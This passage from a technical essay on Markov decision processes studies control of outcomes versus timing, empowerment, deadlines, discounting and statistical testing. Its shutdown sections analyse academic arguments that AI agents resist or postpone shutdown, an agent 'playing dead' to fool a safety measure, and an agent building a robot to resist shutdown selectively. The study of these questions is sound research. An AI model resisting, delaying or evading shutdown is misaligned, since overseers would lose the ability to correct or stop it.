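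The rank is not very useful when the probabilities are estimated, because small errors make nearly every row nonzero and independent. The bound from the start of the section still applies. If $\sum_j c_j\delta_j(s,a)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value for every row, no policy can shift the same combination of outcome probabilities by more than $\varepsilon E[T]$ from its value under the reference policy.

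### Bits about the outcome and bits about the time

Information theory puts control of outcomes and control of timing on one scale. Suppose someone picks a policy at random, with known weights, and an observer sees only how and when the process ends. The mutual information between the policy and what the observer sees is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about the policy. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. By the chain rule of information theory, it splits into two parts:

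$$I(\text{policy};J,T)=I(\text{policy};J)+I(\text{policy};T\mid J).$$

The first part is what an observer learns about the policy from the outcome, and the second is what more the observer learns from the ending time, already knowing the outcome.

A player with 4 units and a target of 8 flips a fair coin to choose between timid and bold play. At fair odds, both policies reach the target with probability 1/2, so the outcome gives 0 bits of information about the policy. Bold play takes exactly one game and timid play takes at least four, so the time gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the policy. The table also includes the same pair at $p=0.45$ and the fast and slow policies from the example with a 500-step delay.

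| Two policies, equally likely | Outcome probability under each | $I(\text{policy};J)$ | $I(\text{policy};T\mid J)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold or timid, $p=0.5$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bold or timid, $p=0.45$ | 0.45, 0.309 | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| Always fast or always slow | 0.5, 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.988 |

In the middle row, a difference of 14 percentage points in the chance of success matters a great deal to a player but amounts to only 0.015 bits, because one win or loss is weak evidence of which policy produced it. For small differences, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference cuts the number of bits to about a quarter. The range of each outcome probability is a better measure than bits of what a decision-maker can gain.

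The second part of the split, $I(\text{policy};T\mid J)$, can be positive even if no policy changes the distribution of $T$. In an earlier example, action $x$ ended the process in $A$ after one step or in $B$ after two, and action $y$ ended it in $A$ after two steps or in $B$ after one. With equal weights, neither $J$ nor $T$ alone gives any information about the action, but the action can be identified from both together, so $I(\text{policy};T\mid J)$ is 1 bit. Testing the timing condition requires $I(\text{policy};T)$ instead.

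Mutual information also depends on the weights. If the player chooses bold play only 1% of the time, the 1 bit at fair odds falls to 0.08 bits, even though the player has the same options. If $I(\text{policy};J)$ is 0, all policies with positive weight give the same outcome probabilities, but other policies may give different ones.

### Empowerment

One way to avoid depending on a particular choice of weights is to use the weights that maximize the information, and this maximum is called the channel capacity. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and its later sensor readings. The maximizing weights are used only to measure influence and do not describe how the agent behaves, even if it is trying to increase its empowerment.

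Empowerment depends on what the sensor registers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) specifies this with a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. In a model with delay-only control, empowerment is positive if the sensor registers the ending time, but zero if it registers only the final outcome and the process is certain to end under every policy.

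Empowerment is usually computed from the state after a fixed number of steps, so it mixes control over timing with control over outcomes. In the first two-speed example, where "slow" has a 0.9 probability of staying and equal exit probabilities, the state after one step shows whether the process has already ended, and the empowerment is 0.76 bits, all due to timing. It falls to 0.40 bits for the state after five steps and 0.07 bits after twenty, because by then the process has probably ended under any policy. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) object in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* that the choice of horizon is arbitrary. Letting the horizon grow does not always help, since in one of their examples the value keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is even or odd. Their own measure of power is based on the best reward an agent can achieve, averaged over randomly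 drawn goals. Later rewards count for less, so a forced wait before a choice lowers the measured power.

If the sensor registers the whole path, empowerment can mostly reflect control over timing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses this version and treats a process that ends early as remaining in its final state until a fixed window closes, so the path shows both the outcome and the ending time. Suppose "go" leads to $A$ or $B$ with equal probability and "wait" leaves the state unchanged. In a window of seven steps, the decision-maker can go at any one step or not at all. Each of these eight choices can be identified from the path with certainty, so the empowerment is $\log_2 8=3$ bits. It grows without limit as the window lengthens, but no choice makes $A$ more likely than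 $B$.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person's empowerment can be arbitrarily large even when it doesn't help them reach any goal. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps, and a robot decides which controls respond. If the robot enables seven switches unrelated to the goals, the person's empowerment is 9 bits, but they cannot achieve any goal. If the robot enables the controls that lead to the goals, the person can achieve any of them, but their empowerment is only 3.7 bits. Control over the ending time can likewise raise empowerment without helping someone who cares only about the outcome.

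Another possible measure is how much the path reveals about which goal a person is pursuing. It depends on the probabilities an observer assigns to the goals beforehand, and it does not measure success either. In one example with two goals, a person achieves the chosen goal 90% of the time and the path reveals 0.9 bits about it. If the controls are swapped, so that pursuing either goal can lead only to the other, the path still reveals 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

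Delay-only control can produce the same mismatch without a swap. Suppose a decision-maker in the two-speed example chooses "fast" when hoping for $A$ and "slow" when hoping for $B$. An observer who knows this can often infer the goal from the ending time, but the decision-maker still gets the desired outcome with probability only $1/2$.

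## Deadlines, interruptions and discounting

At fair odds and with no time limit, a player with 4 units and a target of 8 wins with probability $\tfrac12$ under any policy. Suppose the casino closes after four games. Bold play still wins with probability $\tfrac12$, because it takes only one game. Timid play has to win all four games, so it succeeds with probability $\tfrac1{16}$. The odds and permitted stakes are the same, but the probability of winning now depends on the policy.

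### Deadlines

An equation from the proof of the residual test shows how much a deadline costs. If all the outcome residuals are zero, then for any policy and any number of steps $n$,

$$\Pr(J=j,\ T\le n)=h_j(s)-E\big[h_j(X_n)\,\mathbf 1_{\{T>n\}}\big].$$

The left-hand side is the probability of reaching $j$ by the deadline, and the last term is how much the deadline reduces that probability. In red-and-black, $h(x)=x/a$, so the last term is the expected amount of money still in play at the deadline, divided by the target. After four games the timid player is still playing with probability $\tfrac78$ and, if so, holds 4 units on average. The deadline therefore reduces the probability of reaching the target by $\tfrac78\times\tfrac48=\tfrac7{16}$, from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac1{16}$.

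| Games before closing | Bold play wins | Timid play wins | Timid play unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.641 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.340 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.051 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last term of the equation is never negative, so a deadline can only lower the probabilities of the original outcomes. The removed probability goes to a new outcome, "unfinished". Every model with delay-only control loses that property under at least one deadline. By the timing condition, two policies differ in $\Pr(T\le n)$ for some $n$, so with a deadline at that $n$, they differ in the probability of "unfinished".

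A deadline can lower some outcome probabilities more than others. In the earlier example of selective delay, $p$ usually leads to $A$ and $q$ usually leads to $B$. With a deadline of two steps, a decision-maker who is fast in both states gets $A$ and $B$ with probability 0.5 each. One who is fast in $p$ and slow in $q$ gets $A$ with probability 0.455 and $B$ with probability 0.095. Someone who only wants to avoid $B$ can therefore make it much less likely by being slow in $q$, although without the deadline $B$ would have probability 0.5 whatever they did.

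When the odds are not fair, a deadline can reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose each game is won with probability 0.6 and the player again has 4 units and a target of 8. With no time limit, timid play succeeds with probability 0.835 and bold play with 0.6. Within four games, timid play succeeds with probability only $0.6^4\approx0.13$, while bold play still succeeds with probability 0.6. Working backwards from the deadline gives a maximum of 0.648, which the player can reach by staking 2 units in the first game and playing boldly afterwards.

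For a diffusion with a deadline, *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* recommends maximising both the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the ratio $\mu/\sigma^2$ if possible. Bold play therefore remains optimal when a casino with unfair odds limits the playing time, at least in the continuous versions of red-and-black and roulette.

At fair odds the ratio is always zero, so only $\sigma$ matters. The two driftless diffusions from the earlier table start at $\tfrac12$ with variances 1 and 4, and their probabilities of reaching 1 by time 0.1 are 0.114 and 0.412. At favourable odds, smaller stakes raise the ratio but lower $\sigma$, so the rule does not apply.

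### Interruptions

Instead of a fixed deadline, suppose that before each step the process has probability $1-\gamma$ of being cut off, whatever has happened so far. To end in $j$ at step $n$ from state $s$, it must make $n-1$ moves among the transient states, then jump to $j$, and escape interruption $n$ times. The probability of this is $\gamma^n(Q^{n-1}R)_{sj}$. Summing over $n$ gives

$$E[\gamma^T;\,J=j]=\sum_{n\ge1}\gamma^n(Q^{n-1}R)_{sj}=\big[\gamma\,(I-\gamma Q)^{-1}R\big]_{sj},$$

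where the notation on the left means that runs with any other ending count as zero. This is the earlier formula $NR$ with $\gamma Q$ and $\gamma R$ in place of $Q$ and $R$. The inverse exists for every stationary policy if $\gamma<1$, even an improper one, because no entry of $(\gamma Q)^n$ exceeds $\gamma^n$. A decision-maker who waits forever is certain to suffer an interruption.

The table uses a 10% risk before each step, so $\gamma=0.9$.

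| Process and policy | Success, or $A$ | Ruin, or $B$ | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-and-black from 4 to 8, bold | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Red-and-black from 4 to 8, timid | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.698 |
| Two speeds, always fast | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Two speeds, always slow | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.526 |

Since $1-\gamma^T\le(1-\gamma)T$, the probability of interruption is at most $(1-\gamma)E[T]$. A small risk per step is therefore harmless only if the process is short. If a player with 50 units wants 100 and the risk is one in 10,000 per game, bold play loses almost nothing, while timid play, with its mean of 2,500 games, meets an interruption with probability 0.207. (The bound is 0.25.)

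Policies with the same mean time can have different chances of finishing before an interruption. In Zhong's learning example, all three strategies take one unit of time on average. If interruptions arrive at a rate of one per unit of time, pure accumulation finishes before the first interruption with probability $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, Gaussian learning with probability 0.46 and Poisson learning with probability 0.5. The most variable strategy does best because $\gamma^T$ is convex in $T$, so finishing early by some amount raises the chance of success more than finishing late by the same amount lowers it.

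The outcome probabilities can survive interruption if the risk is lower for slower actions. Suppose "fast" keeps its 10% risk but "slow" has a risk of only about 1.1% per step. Then $A$ has probability 0.45 under both actions, and so does $B$. To check a model for this, let $g_j(s)$ be the probability of reaching $j$ uninterrupted under a reference policy. If action $a$ in state $s$ has survival probability $\gamma(s,a)$, the residual becomes

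$$\gamma(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,g_j(s')-g_j(s),$$

with $g_j$ equal to 1 at $j$ and 0 at the other outcomes. With "always fast" as the reference and a 10% risk for both actions, the residual of "slow" for $A$ is $0.9\,(0.9\times0.45+0.05)-0.45=-0.0405$. With the lower risk it is zero.

### Discounting as a risk of interruption

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward received after $n$ steps by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma<1$ is called the discount factor. A constant risk of interruption has the same effect. If the process survives to step $n$ with probability $\gamma^n$ and pays nothing after an interruption, the expected total of the undiscounted rewards $w_0,w_1,\dots$ is

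$$\sum_{n\ge0}\gamma^n E[w_n],$$

where $E[w_n]$ is the mean reward at step $n$ in the process without interruptions. This is exactly the discounted total. A patient decision-maker who may be cut off at any moment and an impatient one who never will be therefore rank all policies in the same way.

This equivalence holds only if the decision-maker cannot influence the risk. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses seven axioms about rational choice over time to derive a more general discount factor, which may depend on the state and action. If the factor is at most 1, it can still represent a survival probability, as in the example with different risks for "fast" and "slow". But the axioms also allow factors above 1, which cannot be probabilities, provided that discounting prevails in the long run.

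### Hurrying and postponing

Suppose a decision-maker with delay-only control earns $r$ per step before the process ends and $\rho_J$ per step forever afterwards, depending on the outcome. The total discounted reward in a single run is

$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}+\rho_J\,\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

so the value of a policy is

$$V=\frac{r+E[\gamma^T(\rho_J-r)]}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $r=0$ and only outcome $j$ gives a reward, equal to 1 per step, this reduces to $E[\gamma^T;J=j]/(1-\gamma)$. A theorem by de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2025), in *Controlling the Low-Temperature Ising Model Using Spatiotemporal Markov Decision Theory*, gives the same expression as a special case. They write the discounted value of any deterministic stationary policy in terms of the times at which the process first reaches each state. They apply this to a grid of magnetic spins that would take exponentially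 long to align by itself, where a controller flips one spin at a time to speed up the alignment.

Grouping the runs by outcome shows what the decision-maker can change:

$$E[\gamma^T(\rho_J-r)]=\sum_j h_j(s)\,(\rho_j-r)\,E[\gamma^T\mid J=j].$$

The probabilities $h_j(s)$ are fixed, so only the last factor depends on the policy. This factor is larger when $j$ tends to come early. The decision-maker therefore wants to hasten outcomes worth more than $r$ and postpone those worth less.

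Whether they can do both depends on whether they can delay some outcomes without delaying others. In the two-speed example they can't, so all that matters is whether the average outcome is better than continuing. Let $A$ give a reward of 1 per step and $B$ a reward of 0, so the average is 0.5.

| Discount factor | $r=0.2$: fast | $r=0.2$: slow | $r=0.8$: fast | $r=0.8$: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
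| 0.9 | 4.70 | 3.42 | 5.30 | 6.58 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.8 |
| 0.999 | 499.7 | 497.0 | 500.3 | 503.0 |

At $r=0.5$ the two speeds would have equal value. But in the example with $p$ and $q$, the decision-maker can still gain by going fast in $p$, where $A$ is likely, and slow in $q$. With $\gamma=0.9$ this policy has a value of 5.77, compared with 5 for going at the same speed in both states, even though $A$ has probability 0.5 under either policy.

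As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the values in the table grow without limit, but the difference between the speeds does not. For policies with a finite mean time,

$$V\approx\frac{\sum_jh_j(s)\rho_j}{1-\gamma}-E[T(\rho_J-r)].$$

The first term is the same for every proper policy, and the second stays finite. At $r=0.2$, the mean times of 1 and 10 steps give second terms of 0.3 and 3, so "fast" is ahead by 2.7 in the limit.

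A decision-maker who cares only about the long-run average reward per step ignores this difference. In any run that ends, the average tends to $\rho_J$ no matter how long the run took. Its expected value is $\sum_jh_j(s)\rho_j$, so all proper policies have the same expected average, including those with an infinite mean time to the end. A policy that never lets the process end earns $r$ per step. If such a policy is available and $r$ is higher than $\sum_jh_j(s)\rho_j$, the decision-maker should use it.

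### Shutdown as an outcome to avoid

Researchers in AI safety use similar models to study whether an AI system would let people switch it off. They call the decision-maker an agent and usually represent shutdown as an absorbing state. If the agent earns $r>0$ per step while running and nothing after shutdown, then by the formula for $V$, its value is higher when shutdown comes later, so it has a reason to postpone shutdown even if it can't prevent it.

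*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Under the theorem's six assumptions, an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the alternative. Thorstad objects that an agent that cares about human welfare should take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on may end badly. In the formula, the request lowers the $r$ that the agent expects. If that falls below the value of shutdown, the agent has a reason to hurry.

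Turner and colleagues ask what agents with randomly chosen goals would do in a deterministic model where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, travel time stops mattering, and the best policy takes the agent to wherever it can collect the highest reward forever. If the agent can reach eleven states and stay in any of them, each is equally likely to be the best. An agent that would otherwise end up in one of them, such as shutdown, therefore does better by avoiding it under $\tfrac{10}{11}$ of the reward functions. More generally, if one set of terminal states is more than $K$ times as large as another, optimal policies are more than $K$ times as likely to end in it.

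These results hold however long it takes to avoid shutdown, but only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose that avoiding shutdown takes 20 steps without reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of $\rho$ per step, while shutdown gives $\rho_0$ per step from the start. Avoiding shutdown is better only if $\gamma^{20}\rho>\rho_0$. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho$ must be more than eight times $\rho_0$, while at $\gamma=0.999$ a 2.1% advantage is enough. The effect of a forced wait on Turner and colleagues' measure of power also shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\ell$ forced moves, the agent's power is a weighted average of its power after those moves, with weight $\gamma^\ell$, and the mean reward of a random state, with weight $1-\gamma^\ell$.

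The argument assumes complete outcome control, meaning that the agent can choose any terminal state it can reach. With delay-only control, more terminal states would not help, since no policy could make the best one more likely. A farsighted agent would then compare policies only by $E[T(\rho_J-r)]$.

Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they could prove little without assuming identically distributed rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three objections to a later version of the argument: the argument concerns avoiding shutdown rather than pursuing catastrophic goals, feasible technical solutions could remove the threat, and we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what would happen under most rearrangements of its values.

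A related argument by Krakovna and Kramar, which Thorstad also discusses, concerns a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to other states that it never saw in training. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning gives a second function. Under this second function, shutdown is no longer the best choice if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. If training makes the agent equally likely to have learned either function, the agent has at most an even chance of choosing shutdown, and less if there are more such states. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the functions are equally likely, because agents apply what they learned in similar situations. In his view, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it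 has never seen one. This assumption seems the right one to question, since the rest of the argument follows correctly from discounting.

### Shutdown as a waiting time

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether an agent that shuts down in one environment would also shut down in a slightly different one. It groups all the acceptable endings into a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave, and uses two definitions of safety, one based on timing and one on the outcome.

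Under the first definition, a model is safe if every policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most $N$ steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar model, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most $N+1$ steps on average. They measure similarity by comparing rewards and transition probabilities, giving less weight to later differences.

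The theorem also requires that no other state closely resemble a safe one. Without this condition, an agent can "play dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown but from which it can escape with a small probability $\delta$ per step. The escape is certain to happen eventually, but its discounted weight is only

$$E[\gamma^T]=\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, this is about 0.0001. The two models are therefore almost the same by a discounted measure, even though the agent shuts down in one and never does in the other. A discounted comparison can fail to show a complete change of outcome if the change comes late enough.

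A short mean time to shutdown does not make an agent safe in the ordinary sense. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a $1/N$ chance of shutdown to every step of any model makes the mean time to shutdown at most $N$. This is the interruption model from earlier in this section, with $\gamma=1-1/N$, and it does not prevent harm before the interruption. An agent may also resist shutdown for a while and still meet the definition.

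Their second definition, intended for systems such as language models, uses the probability that a fixed policy ever reaches a safe state. It sets no time limit, so an agent could put off shutdown for a very long time without becoming any less safe. For small changes to the model, this probability falls by at most a constant times the size of the change, and the constant is

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1+\frac1{1-\lambda}\Big)$$

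times the number of safe states. Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. It is close to 1 when the process lingers among them. With one safe state, the constant is 110 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 10,100 at $\lambda=0.99$, so slow processes again allow small errors to have large effects.

An analyst who cares about both timing and outcome can build a deadline into the labels. Gunter and colleagues suggest, for example, counting a state as safe only if the agent has shut down within five minutes of deployment. Delaying shutdown past that deadline then changes the outcome.

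### Agents that ignore the time of shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories with the same number of steps before shutdown. The agent would still be able to change the time of its shutdown but would have no reason to do so. Such an agent may prefer making five paperclips in two steps to making three in two steps, but has no preference between either of these and any three-step trajectory.

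Real choices are usually between lotteries, in which each action gives some probability to every length. Thornley argues that competent agents of this kind will satisfy a condition called Neutrality, which means they never give up anything they value merely to shift probability from one length to another. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it.

| Action | Shutdown after 1 step | Shutdown after 2 steps | Mean number of paperclips |
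|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the mean number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it. The argument holds only if resisting has some disadvantage, which Thornley thinks is almost always true because resisting uses up resources.

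With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule that he calls Neutrality+. Let $u_l$ be the agent's mean utility among runs of length $l$ under a given action. An ordinary agent maximises $\sum_l\Pr(T=l)\,u_l$, while a neutral+ agent maximises $\sum_lu_l$. By training the agent to scale its utilities differently for different lengths, the designer can make it behave as if the lengths had whatever fixed probabilities the designer chooses. The agent then treats shutdown as a risk that its own actions cannot affect, which is how interruption is modelled with a discount factor. It can still choose to invest. If one action earns $1 in the first step and another earns $3 in the second, the sums over the two lengths are 2 and 3 with equal scales, so the agent chooses the second action.

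Ignoring the probability of shutdown can lower an agent's average earnings. Suppose an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running in the next step. Stealing leads to early shutdown with probability 0.99, and working legally does so with probability 0.01. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not shutdown comes early, so the neutral agent steals, even though this reduces its mean earnings from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which they could not do if it resisted.

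Other objections rely on a policy's ability to change which runs have a given length. Suppose an agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps, and a coin flip decides whether its third step will be poor or good. In the poor case, it earns nothing in that step and then shuts down. In the good case, it would earn $3, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the flip, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only in the good case.

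| | Poor third step | Shutdown before third step | Good third step | Mean earnings if shutdown comes before third step | Mean earnings if shutdown comes after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | $2 | $2.50 |
| Robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | $2 | $3.33 |

The robot adds good runs to the longer length, so the neutral agent builds it if doing so requires a small enough sacrifice. This is selective delay, because the agent gains by making long runs coincide with good ones even though it has no interest in living longer. Thornley answers that the agent must commit itself before the flip. Afterwards, resisting shutdown requires a sacrifice and brings no benefit at either length, so the agent allows shutdown. He expects such commitments to require sacrifices that people can make larger.

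A similar problem arises if surviving an attempt to resist would show the agent that it is powerful, and so raise the reward it expects from long runs. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would resist only weakly and probably fail. This reply depends on what the agent believes about its own power, so it is less secure than the basic argument about what the agent gives up by resisting.

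Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better for the people the agent serves. He discusses *Towards shutdownable agents*, in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button makes the game longer. According to Thorstad, they score an agent's neutrality by the entropy of the game's length, which is highest when all lengths are equally likely, and its usefulness by how close it comes to collecting the most coins possible at each length. The trained agents score close to the maximum on both. But if the short game offers one coin and the long game offers $C$, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects $(C+1)/2$ coins on average, while one that always extends the game collects $C$. Both get a perfect usefulness score. Thorstad calls the loss a "safety tax" and notes that it can be arbitrarily large, though with these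 two lengths it is always less than half of $C$. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

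## Testing by simulation or from records

The checks so far use the model's transition probabilities. An analyst who has only a simulator or records of past runs must work from samples. Samples can't prove that two probabilities are exactly equal, so the analyst can show only that the probabilities of each ending agree across policies to within some margin, at a stated level of confidence.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) distinguishes three ways of getting samples. An analyst may be able to try any action in any state, may have to start every run from the initial state, or may have only a fixed set of past data.

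### Choosing the policies to compare

Finding that two policies give the same outcome probabilities doesn't prove that all policies do. In the earlier model with states $u$, $v$ and $w$, every policy that takes action 1 in $w$ has a 0.5 probability of reaching $A$ from there, but action 2 raises it to 0.75. Simulation can miss such differences because many tools choose uniformly at random wherever a model leaves a choice open, as Hartmanns and Timmer note in *On-the-fly Confluence Detection for Statistical Model Checking*. The result is correct for that random policy but may not be correct for any other.

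The residual test is more systematic. For each state and each alternative action, the analyst simulates runs that start in that state with that action and compares them with runs that follow a reference policy throughout. With twenty transient states and three actions in each, there are forty alternatives to the reference actions.

Taking the alternative action only once can make its effect too small to detect. In the example with a mean delay of 500 steps, a single slow step raised the probability of $A$ by 0.0001. An ordinary test at the 5% level would need about 525 million runs per policy to have a 90% chance of detecting this. Always going slowly raises the probability by 0.05, which the same test could detect with about 2,100 runs per policy. Taking the alternative action on every visit to the state is therefore better, provided the runs still end. As explained earlier, this never makes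 the effect smaller.

If every run has to start from the initial state, differences in rarely visited states are hard to detect. A difference of 10 percentage points in a state that only 1% of runs reach changes the overall outcome probability by 0.1 percentage points.

Small deviations in different states can also add up. Suppose a process passes through ten states, and each offers an action that leads straight to $A$ with probability 0.04 and otherwise has no effect. If $A$ otherwise has probability 0.5, using one of these actions raises it to 0.52, but using all ten raises it to 0.67. Checking each deviation separately against a margin of 0.05 would miss the combined effect. The analyst can combine the estimated residuals with a bound on the mean running time, as in the earlier section on small amounts of outcome control, or search for policies that raise or lower the probability of each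 outcome.

Lightweight strategy sampling simulates many randomly chosen policies and keeps the best. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that it comes close to the optimum only if good policies are common, and that it gives only one-sided bounds. The maximum is at least as high as the best result found and may be higher, so the search can disprove the outcome condition but cannot establish it. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) applies the method to several objectives at once. Reinforcement learning is another way to search, though Hartmanns and Timmer note that an early version gave no definite error probabilities.

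An analyst who searches for the policies that differ most needs fresh runs for the final comparison. If 100 policies all reach $A$ with probability 0.5 and the analyst simulates each one 1,000 times, the highest observed share will be about 0.54 on average and the lowest about 0.46. The gap of about 8 percentage points between those two policies is due to chance alone.

### Equality within a margin

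An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the hypothesis that two probabilities are equal. Failing to reject that hypothesis is weak support for equality. If the probabilities under two policies are near 0.5 and differ by 0.05, a test at the 5% level with 100 runs of each policy misses the difference about 89% of the time. With ten million runs of each, the same test would almost always reject equality over a difference of 0.001, which may be too small to matter.

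In an equivalence test, the analyst chooses a margin $\Delta$ in advance and starts from the hypothesis that the difference is at least $\Delta$ in either direction, so the data must show that it is smaller. The analyst usually runs two one-sided tests, one against $-\Delta$ and one against $\Delta$, and concludes equivalence if both reject. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits this procedure to Schuirmann and Westlake. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* explains that, at the 5% level, the procedure is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

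The sample size follows from a short calculation. Suppose both policies reach $A$ with probability $p$ and the analyst has $n$ completed runs of each. The estimated difference is then approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The test succeeds if the estimate is closer to zero than $\Delta-1.645\sigma$. A normal variable falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so the test has a 90% chance of success (its power) if $\Delta-1.645\sigma=1.645\sigma$. With $p=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.05$, this gives

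$$n=2p(1-p)\Big(\frac{3.29}{\Delta}\Big)^2=0.5\times\Big(\frac{3.29}{0.05}\Big)^2\approx2{,}165.$$

A margin of 0.01 would require about 54,000 runs per policy. The calculation also assumes that the true difference is exactly zero. With 2,165 runs, the power falls to 83% if the true difference is 0.01 and to 63% if it is 0.02.

Cen, Arani and Tang (2025), in *The Role of Outcome Response Rate in Planning Biosimilar Studies*, use the same margin of 0.05 to compare a copy of a biological drug with the original, but they require a 95% interval to lie within it. For 90% power, that stricter rule would raise the figure here to about 2,600. In their simulations, a study designed for 80% power at a response rate of 0.2 has only 69.9% power if the true rate is 0.25. Planning for a probability of 0.5 avoids this loss of power because the variance is largest there.

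Cen and colleagues also show that the analyst should decide beforehand whether the margin applies to the difference between the probabilities or to their ratio. They converted a margin of 0.05 for the difference into the mathematically equivalent margin for the ratio, and the two tests still disagreed in 3.4% to 24.9% of simulated studies, most often at low response rates.

To claim that forty deviations all stay within the margin, the analyst needs all forty tests to succeed. Each test can stay at the 5% level, because if the claim is false, some deviation exceeds the margin, and the test for that deviation succeeds at most 5% of the time. But if the tests are independent and each has 90% power, all forty succeed only 1.5% of the time. About 4,360 runs per policy raise the overall power to 90%. Ordinary tests for a difference instead produce too many false positives. If no differences exist,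 there is still an 87% chance that at least one of forty independent tests at the 5% level will find one.

The timing condition needs no margin, because one proven difference is enough to meet it. With 2,165 runs of each of two policies, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts both observed cumulative distributions of $T$ within 0.032 of the true ones at every step, with 95% confidence. If the observed distributions differ by more than 0.064 at any step, we can conclude with the same confidence that the policies differ in timing.

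### Unfinished runs

These sample sizes count completed runs, and slow policies leave more runs unfinished. Simulators usually have a cutoff too. The model checker PRISM, for example, lets users set the maximum length of a simulated path.

Discarding the unfinished runs can create a false difference. In the earlier example of selective delay with states $p$ and $q$, a decision-maker who is fast in both states finishes every run at step 2, and half of the runs end in $A$. The table gives the expected results for a decision-maker who is slow in $p$ and fast in $q$.

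| Cutoff | Ended in $A$ | Ended in $B$ | Unfinished | Share of $A$ among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.095 | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.173 |
| 11 steps | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.174 | 0.416 |
| 31 steps | 0.481 | 0.498 | 0.021 | 0.491 |
| 51 steps | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.499 |
| No cutoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both policies eventually reach $A$ with probability 1/2. But with a cutoff of 11 steps and 2,165 runs of each policy, the slower policy would almost certainly appear to make $A$ less likely, whether the analyst used all runs or only the finished ones.

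A safe approach is to allow for every way the unfinished runs could end. The final probability of $A$ is at least the share of all runs that have ended in $A$, and at most that share plus the unfinished share. At 11 steps the range is 0.343 to 0.517, too wide for a margin of 0.05. At 31 steps it is 0.481 to 0.502, and an equivalence test that allows for the worst case needs about 4,500 runs per policy instead of 2,165. Running the simulation for another twenty steps takes less computation than adding those runs.

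### Cumulative incidence

Records often have no common cutoff, because observation of different runs stops at different times. For example, a patient may join a study late or move away. Medical statisticians have methods for such records, including for cases where one outcome prevents the others, which they call competing risks.

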